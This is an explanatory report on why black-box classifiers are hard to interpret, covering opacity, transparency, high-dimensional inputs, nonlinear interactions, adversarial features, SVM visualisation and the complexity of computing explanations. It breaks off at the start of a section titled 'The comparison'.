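# Why black-box classifiers are hard to interpret, and when users need post-hoc explanations

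## What makes a classifier a black box?

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Examples include spam filters and programs that sort tumour scans into benign and malignant. Programmers can write a classifier by hand, but usually a computer learns it from examples. People call a classifier a black box when they cannot follow how it gets from input to output, either because its owner keeps its workings secret or because it is too complex. Many of the most accurate classifiers are black boxes, and organisations use them to help decide who gets a loan or a job interview.

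To build a classifier for loan approval, for example, a bank describes each applicant by features, which are measured properties such as income or the number of late payments. It also has records of old loans, each with the label "repaid" or "defaulted". The bank picks a family of functions, such as weighted sums, whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training is the search for parameter values that minimise a loss function, such as the number of old loans the classifier gets wrong. Weld and Bansal's *Intelligible Artificial Intelligence* describes the standard procedure, in which the developer sets aside some of the records as a test set and uses them only after settling everything else. Predictive performance is how well the classifier does on such unseen cases, and its simplest measure is accuracy, the share of cases it gets right.

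A trained classifier might double an applicant's income in tens of thousands of dollars, subtract three for each late payment, and approve the applicant if the result is above four. Someone who earns $40,000 and has two late payments scores 8 − 6 = 2, so the bank refuses. With one late payment, they would score 5 and the bank would approve. On a chart with income on one axis and late payments on the other, the points that score exactly four form a straight line, called the decision boundary, with approvals on one side and refusals on the other.

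This rule is not a black box, but suppose the bank replaces it with a neural network that takes several hundred features. The network passes the features through layers of weighted sums, with a simple nonlinear step after each. The boundary is now a bent surface in a space with too many dimensions to draw. The bank still has every parameter in a file, but reading them does little to explain the network's decisions.

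### Secrecy, lack of training, and complexity

The three reasons usually given for a model's opacity come from a 2016 paper by the sociologist Jenna Burrell. The owner may conceal the model, the reader may lack the technical training to understand it, or it may be too complex for anyone to understand. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls the first two the political and user-centred dimensions of opacity, and attributes the third mainly to the number of parameters.

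Even a very simple classifier can be a black box if its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, is a trade secret of the company Northpointe. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes how ProPublica journalists examined its results. Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend had received a high-risk rating twice as often as white defendants who did not. The survey also cites a study of 500,000 records in which 29% of consumers had credit scores that differed by at least fifty points between three major American credit bureaus. Either the bureaus' systems have very different undisclosed biases or they are highly arbitrary, and an outsider can't tell which. Disclosing how such systems work would resolve much of this uncertainty without new research.

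A bank can also fix a lack of training. If a loan officer can't read a table of regression weights that a statistician reads easily, the bank can train the officer or hire the statistician. Complexity remains a problem even when the code is open and the reader is an expert, because the expert still can't tell why the classifier refused a particular applicant. The rest of this report is mainly about complexity.

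Philosophers of science had already described the problem in computer simulations. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that bear on whether the result is justified. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. A climate simulation qualifies, since no person or group could reproduce its calculations in practice. A large neural network seems to qualify for the same reason.

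Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that this definition leaves the relevant elements unclear. If a simulation is divided into a few big steps, a scientist can know something about all of them, so the simulation isn't opaque, but if it is divided into single additions, it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Beisbart also thinks that knowing every step would not be enough. A hypothetical super-scientist who has checked all the computations knows that some variable went above 1 and what the values were one step earlier. She may still not grasp that those earlier values are the reason, or be able to work out what would have happened had one of them been different.

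Beisbart calls a method opaque to the extent that average scientists find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. On this account, understanding requires, in particular, the ability to infer how the outcome would change if the setup were slightly different, and what difference in the setup would have led to another outcome. Both inferences are easy with the toy loan rule. One more late payment lowers the score by three points, and the refused applicant would have been approved with one fewer late payment or a little over $10,000 more in income. A person can't make either inference from a printout of a large network's parameters.

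Users can try to understand a classifier by changing the input, running it again and comparing the outputs. Beisbart considers this approach for simulations and objects partly that rerunning a climate model takes a lot of computing time. That objection applies less well to classifiers, which often return a prediction in a fraction of a second. But reruns of either kind of model mostly teach people qualitative rules of thumb, when they often want exact quantities. With many features, there are also far too many variations to try. Still, quick reruns are a real advantage that classifiers have over climate models, and many explanation methods rely on them.

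Philosophers also disagree about whether opacity is a fact about the person or about the machine. Humphreys defines it relative to a person. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from the observer's limitations. *On the opacity of deep neural networks* takes nearly the opposite view and grants that in a sense these networks are not opaque at all, since every multiplication can be printed out. The disagreement makes little difference to the refused applicant, because a human has to follow the reasons either way.

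### Three meanings of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called their models interpretable without defining the word. He distinguished three things they might mean by a transparent model.

The strictest standard is simulatability, which requires that a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. What counts as reasonable is subjective, though Lipton thinks the limits of human cognition restrict how far people can disagree about it. He also notes that a large model may need few steps to make a prediction. For example, a decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no tests on features, ending in a class. A full tree ten tests deep contains 1,023 tests, but each applicant passes through only ten, so one decision is easy to follow even though the whole tree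 is hard to hold in mind.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, cites interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. The features in FICO's model include debt ratio and the number of late payments, so each weight seems to have a plain meaning. Lipton warns against trusting that impression too far. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the features also include old age, infancy or immune deficiency. If frail people get vaccinated more often and the model has no feature for frailty, vaccination acts as a proxy for frailty and appears to raise the risk. A model whose features are anonymous or heavily engineered isn't decomposable.

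Lipton's last sense, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training converges to a unique solution, even on unseen data. Deep neural networks (those with many layers) have no such guarantee. Grote noted in 2023 that there was still no widely accepted mathematical explanation of why they perform as well as they do on new data. Lipton points out that humans aren't transparent in any of the three senses.

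Later writers have kept Lipton's terms but changed their meanings. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, treats the senses as nested levels, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton's definitions don't imply this. A tiny model with three anonymous inputs is easy to compute by hand, but it isn't decomposable, because its parts mean nothing to the person computing. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts its models under the same three headings and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. But it defines algorithmic transparency as having a mathematical process from input to output that is open to scrutiny. A network with published parameters might pass that test but would fail Lipton's.

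Lipton denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are inherently interpretable, since a large enough one may be less transparent than a compact neural network. This contradicts the common belief that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. For example, a network with four inputs, three hidden units and one output has 19 parameters, and a patient person can work through it with a calculator. A linear model with 10,000 features needs 10,000 multiplications for each prediction, so it is less transparent than the small network if transparency means simulatability.

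Weld and Bansal instead propose calling a model interpretable to the degree that a human can predict how changing one feature will change the output. Their example is a linear model that classifies a text as positive or negative from the presence of thousands of words. No one can hold the whole model in mind, but anyone can look up a word's weight and see what deleting that word would do. By this standard, a huge linear model keeps much of its transparency, provided that its features are meaningful. That condition is often a problem, because linear models frequently need heavily engineered features to match the performance of deep networks, which can work from nearly raw data. I think Lipton's point still holds as a point about size, but it does not make the two kinds of model equally readable.

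### Explanations from outside the model

The alternative to a transparent model is a post-hoc explanation, which someone produces after training to explain the model's behaviour without changing the model. Lipton associates transparency with the question of how a model works, and post-hoc explanation with the question of what else a user can learn from it. A post-hoc explanation may be a sentence, a picture that highlights part of an image, or a set of similar cases. The bank might tell the applicant that the late payments counted most against the application, or show some past borrowers with similar records who defaulted. The two approaches overlap, since people use some post-hoc tools to try to find out what particular parameters do, which is part of how the model works.

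People are interpretable only in this second way. A loan officer can give reasons for a refusal although nobody can inspect the officer's brain, and the process that made the decision may be separate from the one that produces the reasons. The later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* counts it as an advantage that such explanations don't reduce predictive performance. But the explanation differs from what the system computes, so it may leave out something important. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes the model's real computation. Guidotti and colleagues use the related word fidelity for how well a simple imitation reproduces the outputs of a black box. They distinguish fidelity from accuracy, which compares outputs with the truth, so an imitation can have perfect fidelity to an inaccurate classifier.

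Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as the refusal of a particular applicant. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all inputs, which is closer to what a regulator or the bank's own auditor would want. In a linear model the two are nearly the same, because the same weights apply to every applicant. In a decision tree, one path from root to leaf is a local explanation and the whole tree is a global one. For a large neural network, it may be possible to give a local explanation even when there is no short global one.

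How well someone can explain a classifier also depends on what they can access. Weld and Bansal distinguish a model whose many parameters are visible but unreadable from one available only through a remote service, where a user can send an image and get back only a label. Some explanation methods need access to a model's internals, while model-agnostic methods only submit inputs and record outputs, so they work on both secret and complex models. In *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017) consider the most restricted case, in which a physician uses a diagnostic tool without knowing what kind of model it contains or which patients its makers trained it on. Their method starts with only the physician's own case and tests invented variations of it until the prediction changes.

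### A short history

Users could ask programs for reasons well before neural networks were common. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, which advised doctors on bacterial infections. It was an expert system, a program that reasons from if-then rules written with the help of specialists. When MYCIN prompted the doctor for information, the doctor could type "why", and the program displayed the rule it was applying. This explanation was faithful and took little extra work to produce, because the program already used that rule in its reasoning. Neural networks, which became popular in the late 1980s, have no such rules to display. In the 1990s, researchers tried to recover some through rule extraction, which finds readable rules that reproduce a trained network's outputs. Some methods analyzed the network's weights unit by unit. Trepan, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik developed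 in the middle of the decade, instead queried the network and built a decision tree from its outputs.

Explaining single predictions of any classifier became a research topic of its own around 2010, though there was earlier work. In 1999, for example, Rich Caruana and colleagues suggested reporting the cases that a model treats as most similar to the new one. Laugel and colleagues list the 2009 and 2010 work of Baehrens and colleagues among the early model-agnostic methods. It approximated a classifier with a smoother function and calculated which features, if changed slightly, would most affect the predicted class. In 2016 Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, which fits a small linear model to a classifier's behaviour near one input. By 2018 there were enough such methods for Guidotti and colleagues to write a long survey sorting them. Only a few of the works they reviewed considered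 the user's expertise, and none included real experiments on how long a person needs to understand an explanation.

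## Why do many inputs and nonlinear rules defeat inspection?

When the bank replaced its two-feature loan rule with a neural network, the number of features rose to several hundred and the rule was no longer a weighted sum. Either change alone would have made the classifier harder to read. Having so many features causes trouble even for a loan officer who only wants to compare one applicant with others, without looking at how the network works.

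### Many inputs

An officer trying to understand a refusal might look up past applicants with similar records. This works well when each record has two features, but when it has ten, hardly any past applicants are similar on all of them.

To see why, suppose that each of p features runs from 0 to 1 and that past cases are spread evenly over all the combinations. These combinations fill a cube with sides of length 1 and a volume of 1 (a square, if p is 2). A smaller cube inside it with sides of length e has a volume of e^p, so it holds a fraction e^p of the cases. For it to hold a fraction r of the cases, e^p must equal r, which gives e = r^(1/p).

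In two dimensions, 1% of the cases fit in a square with sides of 0.1, a tenth of each feature's range. In ten dimensions, the cube needs sides of 0.63 to hold 1% of the cases and about 0.80 to hold 10% (Bourel, 2019, *Curse of dimensionality*). So if the officer selects the most similar 1% of past applicants, their incomes can span 63% of the range, and so can every other feature. With a hundred features, the span is over 95%.

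Taking fewer cases doesn't help much. Bourel notes that an average over fewer observations is less reliable, and the cube shrinks very slowly anyway. With ten features, the bank would need about ten billion records to expect one applicant within a window a tenth as wide as each feature's range. George Mason University's *Introduction to Local Methods for Regression and Classification* adds that the nearest neighbours of a case in the middle of the cube can be closer to the outer wall than to that case. The small cube with sides of 0.63 reaches 0.315 from the centre, which leaves only 0.185 to the wall.

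Classifiers that look up neighbours assume that similar points have similar labels, but points in high-dimensional spaces tend never to be close together, according to course slides from Northeastern University (2023). This is equally a problem for explanations that show similar cases. If a lender justifies a refusal by citing a "similar" borrower who defaulted, the applicant may reasonably reply that this borrower had twice the income and half the debt.

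The calculation overstates the difficulty because real data are not evenly spread. Income, rent and savings tend to rise together, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness. Neighbour methods do well on images of handwritten digits. *Example*, a teaching page on that case, suggests that the images may lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than pixels. Distances along such a surface are meaningful again, but the officer then needs to know what the surface is, and nobody can work that out from a list of features.

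Analysts can also plot the data, but a chart has two axes, so they first use programs to reduce the many features to two. Principal component analysis projects the data onto the plane in which they vary most, while t-SNE and UMAP use nonlinear mappings designed to keep close neighbours together. Sohns (2026), in *Interactive Exploration of Model Predictions for Multivariate Data*, warns that these plots can distort both neighbourhoods and decision boundaries.

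The simplest distortion appears when the loan rule has a third feature. Suppose savings also count towards the score, but the bank plots only income and late payments. Two applicants with the same income and late payments share a dot, even if one has savings and gets the loan while the other has none and is refused. No line on the chart separates approvals from refusals, even though the true boundary is a flat plane. With hundreds of hidden features, almost any point on the chart can represent both approved and refused applicants.

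The bending methods can separate such people, but they distort distances. A centimetre on the map no longer corresponds to any fixed change in the features, so an applicant who appears far from the boundary may be close to it. Sohns instead draws small linear maps around one case at a time. These preserve distances better, and Sohns used them to find boundaries closer to the case than earlier tools had found. An analyst who trusted the earlier pictures would have thought some predictions safer than they were.

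### Nonlinear rules

In a linear model such as the toy loan rule, each weight is the same for every applicant, so a late payment subtracts three points whatever else is in the file. In a nonlinear model, a feature's effect can depend on the values of other features, which statisticians call an interaction.

Interactions between features can completely hide the effect of one of them. Suppose a bank near a border lends in dollars and euros, and its classifier predicts default whenever the borrower earns one currency and owes the other.

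| Salary in | Loan in | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| dollars | dollars | repays |
| dollars | euros | defaults |
| euros | dollars | defaults |
| euros | euros | repays |

Logicians call this pattern exclusive-or, because the result is "default" when exactly one of the two currencies is the euro. If the applicants are spread evenly over the four rows, the classifier predicts default for half of those with dollar salaries and half of those with euro salaries. The currency of the salary therefore has no average effect on the prediction, and neither does the currency of the loan, even though the two together determine every prediction.

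No weighted sum can reproduce the table. With dollars coded as 0 and euros as 1, the score is b + w₁ × salary + w₂ × loan, and the model predicts default when the score is above zero. The two default rows require b + w₂ > 0 and b + w₁ > 0, so their sum, 2b + w₁ + w₂, must be positive. The two repayment rows require b ≤ 0 and b + w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0, so the same sum must be zero or less.

An auditor who tests one feature at a time and averages over all applicants would conclude that neither currency matters. Testing on a single applicant works better, because changing either currency flips that person's prediction. But the result doesn't carry over to other people, since switching from a dollar salary to a euro salary helps one borrower and hurts another. Sohns complains that common explanation methods mostly report the effects of individual features and rarely capture how features act together.

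Testing features in combination as well as singly requires many more tests. A hundred features form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and nearly four million groups of four. *Interpreting Black-box Machine Learning Models for High Dimensional Datasets* (Karim, Shajalal and colleagues, 2022) uses datasets of up to 20,531 features, which form about 211 million pairs. A trained model may use only a few of these, but someone has to find out which. The usual shortcut of picking the features that matter singly and then looking for interactions among them fails for exclusive-or.

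Some models use all the combinations at once. A support vector machine, or SVM, is a classifier that places its boundary to leave the widest possible gap between two classes. In its polynomial version, the boundary is a weighted sum over products of features. For a digit image of 784 pixels and products of up to three pixels, there are about 81 million weights. They never have to be written out, because a formula called a kernel compares two images as if every product had been multiplied out. This saves a great deal of computing, but Groenen and Greenacre (2023) call the loss of interpretation in terms of the original variables a major drawback of kernels. *To feature space and back* describes a way to recover some of this interpretation, through a search for the largest weights in a polynomial SVM that avoids constructing all of them. A list of the top products is still only a partial account,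 and for an image it would consist of items like "pixel 310 times pixel 311 times pixel 338".

### How a network divides its inputs

Neural networks get their nonlinearity from simpler parts, most commonly the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Two ReLUs are enough for the currency example. Let s be the sum of the two inputs, so s is 0, 1 or 2. The first unit computes ReLU(s), the second computes ReLU(s − 1), and the network outputs the first minus twice the second. The output is 0 when s = 0, 1 when s = 1, and 2 − 2 = 0 when s = 2. If an output of 1 means default, the network matches the table.

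Now let the inputs be fractions, such as the share of a salary that an employer pays in euros. As long as s is below 1, the second unit is off and the output is simply the salary share plus the loan share. Each feature has a weight of +1. Once s passes 1, the second unit switches on and the output becomes 2 minus both shares, so each feature has a weight of −1. The network has cut the square of possible inputs into two regions along a diagonal line, and each region has its own linear rule. (It also gives its worst score to a borrower whose salary and loan are both half in euros, although that person's currencies match. Nothing in the four rows rules this out.)

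Larger ReLU networks work the same way. For any input, some units are on and the rest are off. While that pattern stays fixed, each unit that is on passes its number along, each unit that is off contributes nothing, and the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Inputs that share a pattern form a region with one linear rule. A network with n units has at most 2ⁿ patterns. A single layer of twenty units can divide a space of twenty or more features into 1,048,576 regions, and image classifiers have many thousands of units. Training usually produces far fewer regions than the maximum, but still far too many to list.

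The bank can compute an exact, readable rule for every applicant, but the rule applies only within that applicant's region. It is a good guide to what to change when the region is wide, but when the region is narrow, another $500 of income may move the applicant into one where the weights are different, perhaps with the opposite sign. A table of weights for one region doesn't show how wide that region is.

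### Features and units without meanings

A weight of minus three on late payments is informative because people know what a late payment is. Many classifiers take inputs that mean almost nothing by themselves, such as the brightness of pixel 310 in an image of a handwritten digit. If someone had written the digit slightly further to the right, nearly every pixel along the strokes would have a different value, but the digit would be the same.

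Other classifiers work on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network learns to use in place of the original features. Karim and colleagues compress thousands of features into an embedding and then classify that. They concede that nobody can trace the resulting predictions back to the input. To explain the predictions, they rank the original features by how much the network relies on them, check the ranking by changing feature values, and then train a simpler model on the top features to imitate the network. A later section discusses whether such imitations are faithful.

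Some units inside a network have clearer meanings than the pixels, but many respond to several unrelated things. This happens because a network can store a pattern as a combination of units, which researchers call a distributed representation. Suppose two units have to represent fur, wheels and handwriting. The network can give each pattern its own direction on a chart of the two units' activity, with the directions 120 degrees apart. If fur points along the first unit's axis, then the first unit responds to all three patterns and the second responds to wheels and handwriting. This does little harm as long as the three rarely appear together. But someone who looks at one unit at a time won't find a clear meaning for either, even though the pair represents the three patterns quite well.

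Researchers have tried to undo this mixing with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that express a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Many of these directions match a single recognisable thing. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic used a related method to trace how one of the company's language models arrived at particular answers. They reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which is a lot more than researchers could have managed a few years earlier. The same month, a Google DeepMind team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a plain linear classifier at detecting harmful requests of an unfamiliar kind. Both results concern language models, which are much larger than most classifiers, but no one can yet produce a complete list of an arbitrary trained network's parts and their meanings. In 2026,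 Sohns still described the relationships learned by models of ordinary tabular data as often inaccessible.

### Patterns that people do not perceive

Even a complete list of what a classifier relies on might include things people have no word for. Training rewards the classifier for using whatever predicts the label, whether or not a person would use it.

Sometimes the pattern a classifier learns is easy to see and plainly wrong. In their paper on LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to call an animal a wolf if the picture had snow in it. Researchers call this shortcut learning, which means relying on a pattern that holds in the training data but fails elsewhere.

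A less familiar kind of pattern holds up on new data, but people can't see it. The evidence for it comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. For example, an altered photograph of a dog still looks like a dog, but the classifier calls it a cat. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the alteration often adds real evidence of "cat" that is invisible to people, though many researchers had taken these examples for glitches.

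Their definitions make this precise for two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. It is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning that the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if that average stays above zero even when an adversary makes the worst small change to each input. Some features are useful but not robustly so. Ordinary training minimises error without distinguishing the two kinds, so a classifier will pick up both. Training does not favour a pattern people recognise, such as a tail, over any other pattern that predicts equally well.

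To test whether such fragile features exist, Ilyas and colleagues took photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, and chose a random target class for each. They altered each image slightly until an ordinary trained classifier assigned it to the target class, then relabelled it to match. A typical image in the resulting training set looks like a dog but is labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

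The new classifier labeled 63.3% of the normal photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% for a normally trained classifier and about 10% for guessing. On a restricted version of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the figures were 87.9% for the new classifier and 96.6% for normal training. The visible content of the training images had almost nothing to do with their labels, so the classifier must have learned mostly from the invisible changes.

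A follow-up by Gabriel Goh found that the alterations leaked a small amount of visible evidence. But I don't see how leakage could explain the results of a harsher version that Ilyas and colleagues also ran. In that version the target depended on the true class, so that all the dogs might become cats and all the cats birds. A classifier that learned from the visible content would therefore call every normal dog a cat. Accuracy fell to 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the restricted ImageNet, still far above chance.

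Ilyas and colleagues argue that if a classifier relies on features people can't perceive, no explanation of it can be both faithful and meaningful to people, because a meaningful one would have to leave those features out. They think this has to be fixed during training, by steering the classifier towards features that people recognise.

Later work has narrowed the claim without overturning the experiment. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes fragile features that are artifacts of a dataset from those entangled with visible patterns, and argues that fragile features may be more interpretable than they look. People can also perceive them to some extent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses a study in which people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images, and did well above chance on most of them. *Adversarial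 Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that fragile features are much less useful when networks are trained in other ways, which suggests that they are partly a product of the standard training method. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes adversarial examples that involve no useful feature at all. It calls these adversarial bugs, blind spots specific to one set of weights, a possibility Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for in a footnote.

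Blind spots can't explain the 63.3%, because training on one network's flaws wouldn't enable another network to recognise normal cats. So classifiers use real patterns that people mostly miss. The experiment doesn't show how much a typical prediction depends on these patterns, and it covers only images. A loan classifier with features such as income and debt may have less room for such patterns, though with several hundred features it could easily have some.

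Not knowing how a classifier reached its prediction matters when the user disagrees with it. If a classifier calls a scan malignant and a doctor sees nothing wrong, the classifier might be relying on an irrelevant feature that correlated with malignancy in its training data, or on a real sign that doctors have never learned to see. The doctor can't tell which from the prediction alone, because it is the same in both cases.

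### Can technical analysis interpret a model on its own?

Vladimir Cherkassky and Sauptik Dhar, electrical engineers at the University of Minnesota, think the doctor's problem has no purely technical solution. They argue that a meaningful interpretation of a predictive model requires knowledge of the field where people use it, as well as analysis of the model and its data.

*Vladimir Cherkassky Responds on Foundations of Simplicity* uses VC theory, a mathematical account of learning from limited samples, to argue that finite data can yield a model that predicts well but cannot yield the true model. Classical statisticians assumed that data consist of a fixed rule plus noise. If the assumption holds and there are enough data, they can recover the rule, and since there is only one, it makes sense to ask what it means. A model built for prediction is not unique in this way, because a quite different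 one may predict just as well.

Dhar and Cherkassky, in *Visualization and Interpretation of SVM Classifiers*, illustrate this with an artificial problem with two features and two curved, noisy classes. They trained two SVMs with different settings on the same 50 cases. Both had a 2% error on a separate set of 50, so a developer would have no reason to prefer either. To extract rules from each SVM, they labeled a thousand extra points near the boundary with its predictions and fitted a decision tree to all the data. On 2,000 test cases, each tree's error was within 0.05 percentage points of its SVM's. But the two trees differed greatly, especially near the top, where a reader would look for the most important feature. Dhar and Cherkassky ask which tree a clinician should believe.

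In the second experiment, the classifiers had to tell handwritten fives from eights using 784 pixels and 1,000 training images. The SVM had a test error of 1.23%, compared with 6.48% for the tree extracted from it. With a polynomial kernel, the errors were 1.98% and 8.47%. The trees did worse because a few if-then rules on single pixels can't follow a curved boundary in 784 dimensions. Both SVMs and both trees classified every training image correctly, so the problem could not be detected from the training results.

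These results are convincing, but they support only part of the argument. When two equally good models use different rules, it is hard to tell from them why some patients die after a transplant. But the question of why the hospital's model predicted that a particular patient would die is about that model alone, so it doesn't matter that another model would have used other rules. The two trees in the first experiment came from different SVMs, and each may fairly describe the SVM it came from. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, warns that researchers often conflate explaining the world with predicting it. Cherkassky and Dhar avoid that mistake, but their argument comes close to conflating explaining the world with explaining the model.

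Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, separates the two with an example without a black box. The economist Thomas Schelling modelled segregation with two kinds of coins on a checkerboard. A coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind, and after enough moves the board is segregated. Anyone can understand this model completely. But when Schelling published it, nobody had evidence that such preferences drive real people's moves, so it couldn't explain why actual cities are segregated. Sullivan calls this lack of evidence "link uncertainty" and argues that it limits understanding of the world much more than opacity does. This agrees with Cherkassky and Dhar that something from outside the model is necessary, but implies that their point applies equally to transparent models.

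The philosopher Deborah Mayo, replying to Cherkassky on the same page, objects that prediction from a fixed set of candidate models is only one part of science, and that setting up such a problem already takes background knowledge, for instance to ensure that the cases are comparable. If so, researchers use domain knowledge before training as well as after it. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2025), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, argue instead that building a model is mostly independent of the theories of the field. That would help explain why so much interpretation is left until after training.

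Technical analysis can identify at least part of what a classifier depends on, but it can't determine whether the classifier ought to depend on it. For the wolf classifier, a purely technical test can establish that the prediction depends on the patch at the bottom of the photograph. A person has to recognise the patch as snow, and needs some knowledge of wolves to judge that snow is a bad reason for the prediction.

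Cherkassky and Dhar's own graphical method is a good example of what technical analysis can do without domain knowledge. It also avoids the usual defect of flat pictures, since it projects the data in the one direction that matters for the prediction. The method has three steps:

1. Train an SVM and tune its settings on separate data.
2. Give each case its score, f(x). For a linear SVM this is w · x + b, which measures how far the case lies from the boundary and on which side. For a kernel SVM it is a weighted sum of the case's similarities to certain training cases, called support vectors.
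3. Draw a histogram of the scores, with a separate colour for each true class.

A score of zero marks the boundary, and +1 and −1 mark the edges of the gap that the SVM was trained to keep clear. For the fives and eights, the training scores form two separate clusters at these edges, while the test scores overlap. A user can quickly see that perfect separation in training is a poor guide to how well the SVM will separate new cases.

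In *Simple Method for Interpretation of High-Dimensional Nonlinear SVM Classification Models*, Cherkassky and Dhar also apply the histogram of projections to 301 patients who had received blood or marrow transplants. The SVM used 14 features to predict who would be alive a year later, and its developers had weighted a missed death three or four times as heavily as a false alarm. Of the 183 patients it classed as survivors, 13 (7%) died. Of the 118 it classed as deaths, 56 (47%) survived. A doctor can therefore trust a prediction of survival much more than a prediction of death. A table of errors would give the same percentages, but the histogram also shows how far the errors lie from the decision boundary. It does not show which of the 14 features put a patient on one side or the other, because the projection merges them into a single score.

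## Is a neural network provably harder to explain than a linear model or a tree?

A doctor looking at Cherkassky and Dhar's histogram may still want to know which of the 14 features led the SVM to predict a patient's death. If the model is open, a computer can answer such questions exactly by trying every combination of feature values. But each extra yes-or-no feature doubles the number of combinations. A hundred such features have about 10³⁰ combinations, and a computer testing a billion a second would need 40 trillion years to try them all.

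Some families of models allow shortcuts, and Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) worked out which ones in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. They call one family more interpretable than another if answering a given question about its predictions is a fundamentally easier computational problem. They proved a good part of the common belief that linear models and decision trees are easier to explain than neural networks. However, the proofs rest on unproved assumptions, and for one of their questions linear models do no better than networks.

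### Three questions about one refusal

Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has a high income and no past default, or if the applicant has a guarantor (someone who promises to pay if the borrower doesn't). One applicant has a high income, a past default and no guarantor, so the bank refuses.

The applicant might ask for the smallest change that would have led to approval. Either a clean record or a guarantor would have been enough. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) work through a rule of the same form in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* and point out that the two changes guarantee different things. A guarantor leads to approval whatever the other features are, while a clean record does so only if the income stays high.

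The applicant might instead ask for a sufficient reason, a set of feature values that fixes the prediction whatever the other features are. The default and the missing guarantor together are sufficient, because they lead to refusal at any income. Neither is sufficient alone, because someone with a default can still get the loan with a guarantor, and someone without a guarantor can get it with a high income and a clean record. So the smallest sufficient reason has two features. Any sufficient reason must include at least one feature from every change that would reverse the decision, since otherwise someone could make that change and get approved.

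A lender might want to know how often people with a default get approved. If the bank fixes only the default, there are four ways to fill in the other two features, which Barceló and colleagues call completions. The rule approves the two that include a guarantor, so the share is one half. This isn't the approval rate among real people with defaults, because the count treats all completions as equally likely. If only 5% of these people have guarantors, the bank approves 5% of them. (A later section uses the same rule to work out Shapley values, which also average over combinations of features.)

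### Classes of difficulty

Anyone can answer these questions by hand for three features. Complexity theory studies how the work grows with the size of the problem. A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. Theorists treat problems in P as tractable.

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a list of 300 names is easy, but nobody knows how to find such a group significantly faster than by trying all groups of 300. The question "Can k changes or fewer flip this prediction?" is also in NP, because one run of the model checks a proposed set of changes.

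The friends problem is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and that a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for everything else in NP. As of early December 2026, nobody had settled whether such an algorithm exists. Most computer scientists believe that it doesn't, and therefore that P and NP are different, according to Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put his confidence that they are different at 96% in November 2026. He had earlier lowered it from 97% to 95%, in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), because of the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that a standard NP-complete problem takes exponential time. So it's wrong to read "NP-complete" as "takes exponential time", as many older explanations did.

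The class coNP is defined like NP, except that every "no" answer, rather than every "yes" answer, has a proof that is quick to check. Testing whether a proposed reason is sufficient is a coNP problem. One person with a default whom the rule approves is enough to refute the claim that the default alone explains the refusal. If the claim is true, there may be no quick way to confirm it.

Finding a smallest sufficient reason combines the two difficulties. The question is whether there is a set of at most k features such that no completion changes the prediction. Even if the computer guesses the right set, it still has to solve a coNP problem to check it. Questions with this structure belong to a class called Σ₂ᵖ, at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Theorists believe some of them are harder than anything in NP. The class #P contains the counting versions of NP problems, such as how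 many groups of 300 friends there are. Theorists believe the hardest of these are harder still.

### The comparison

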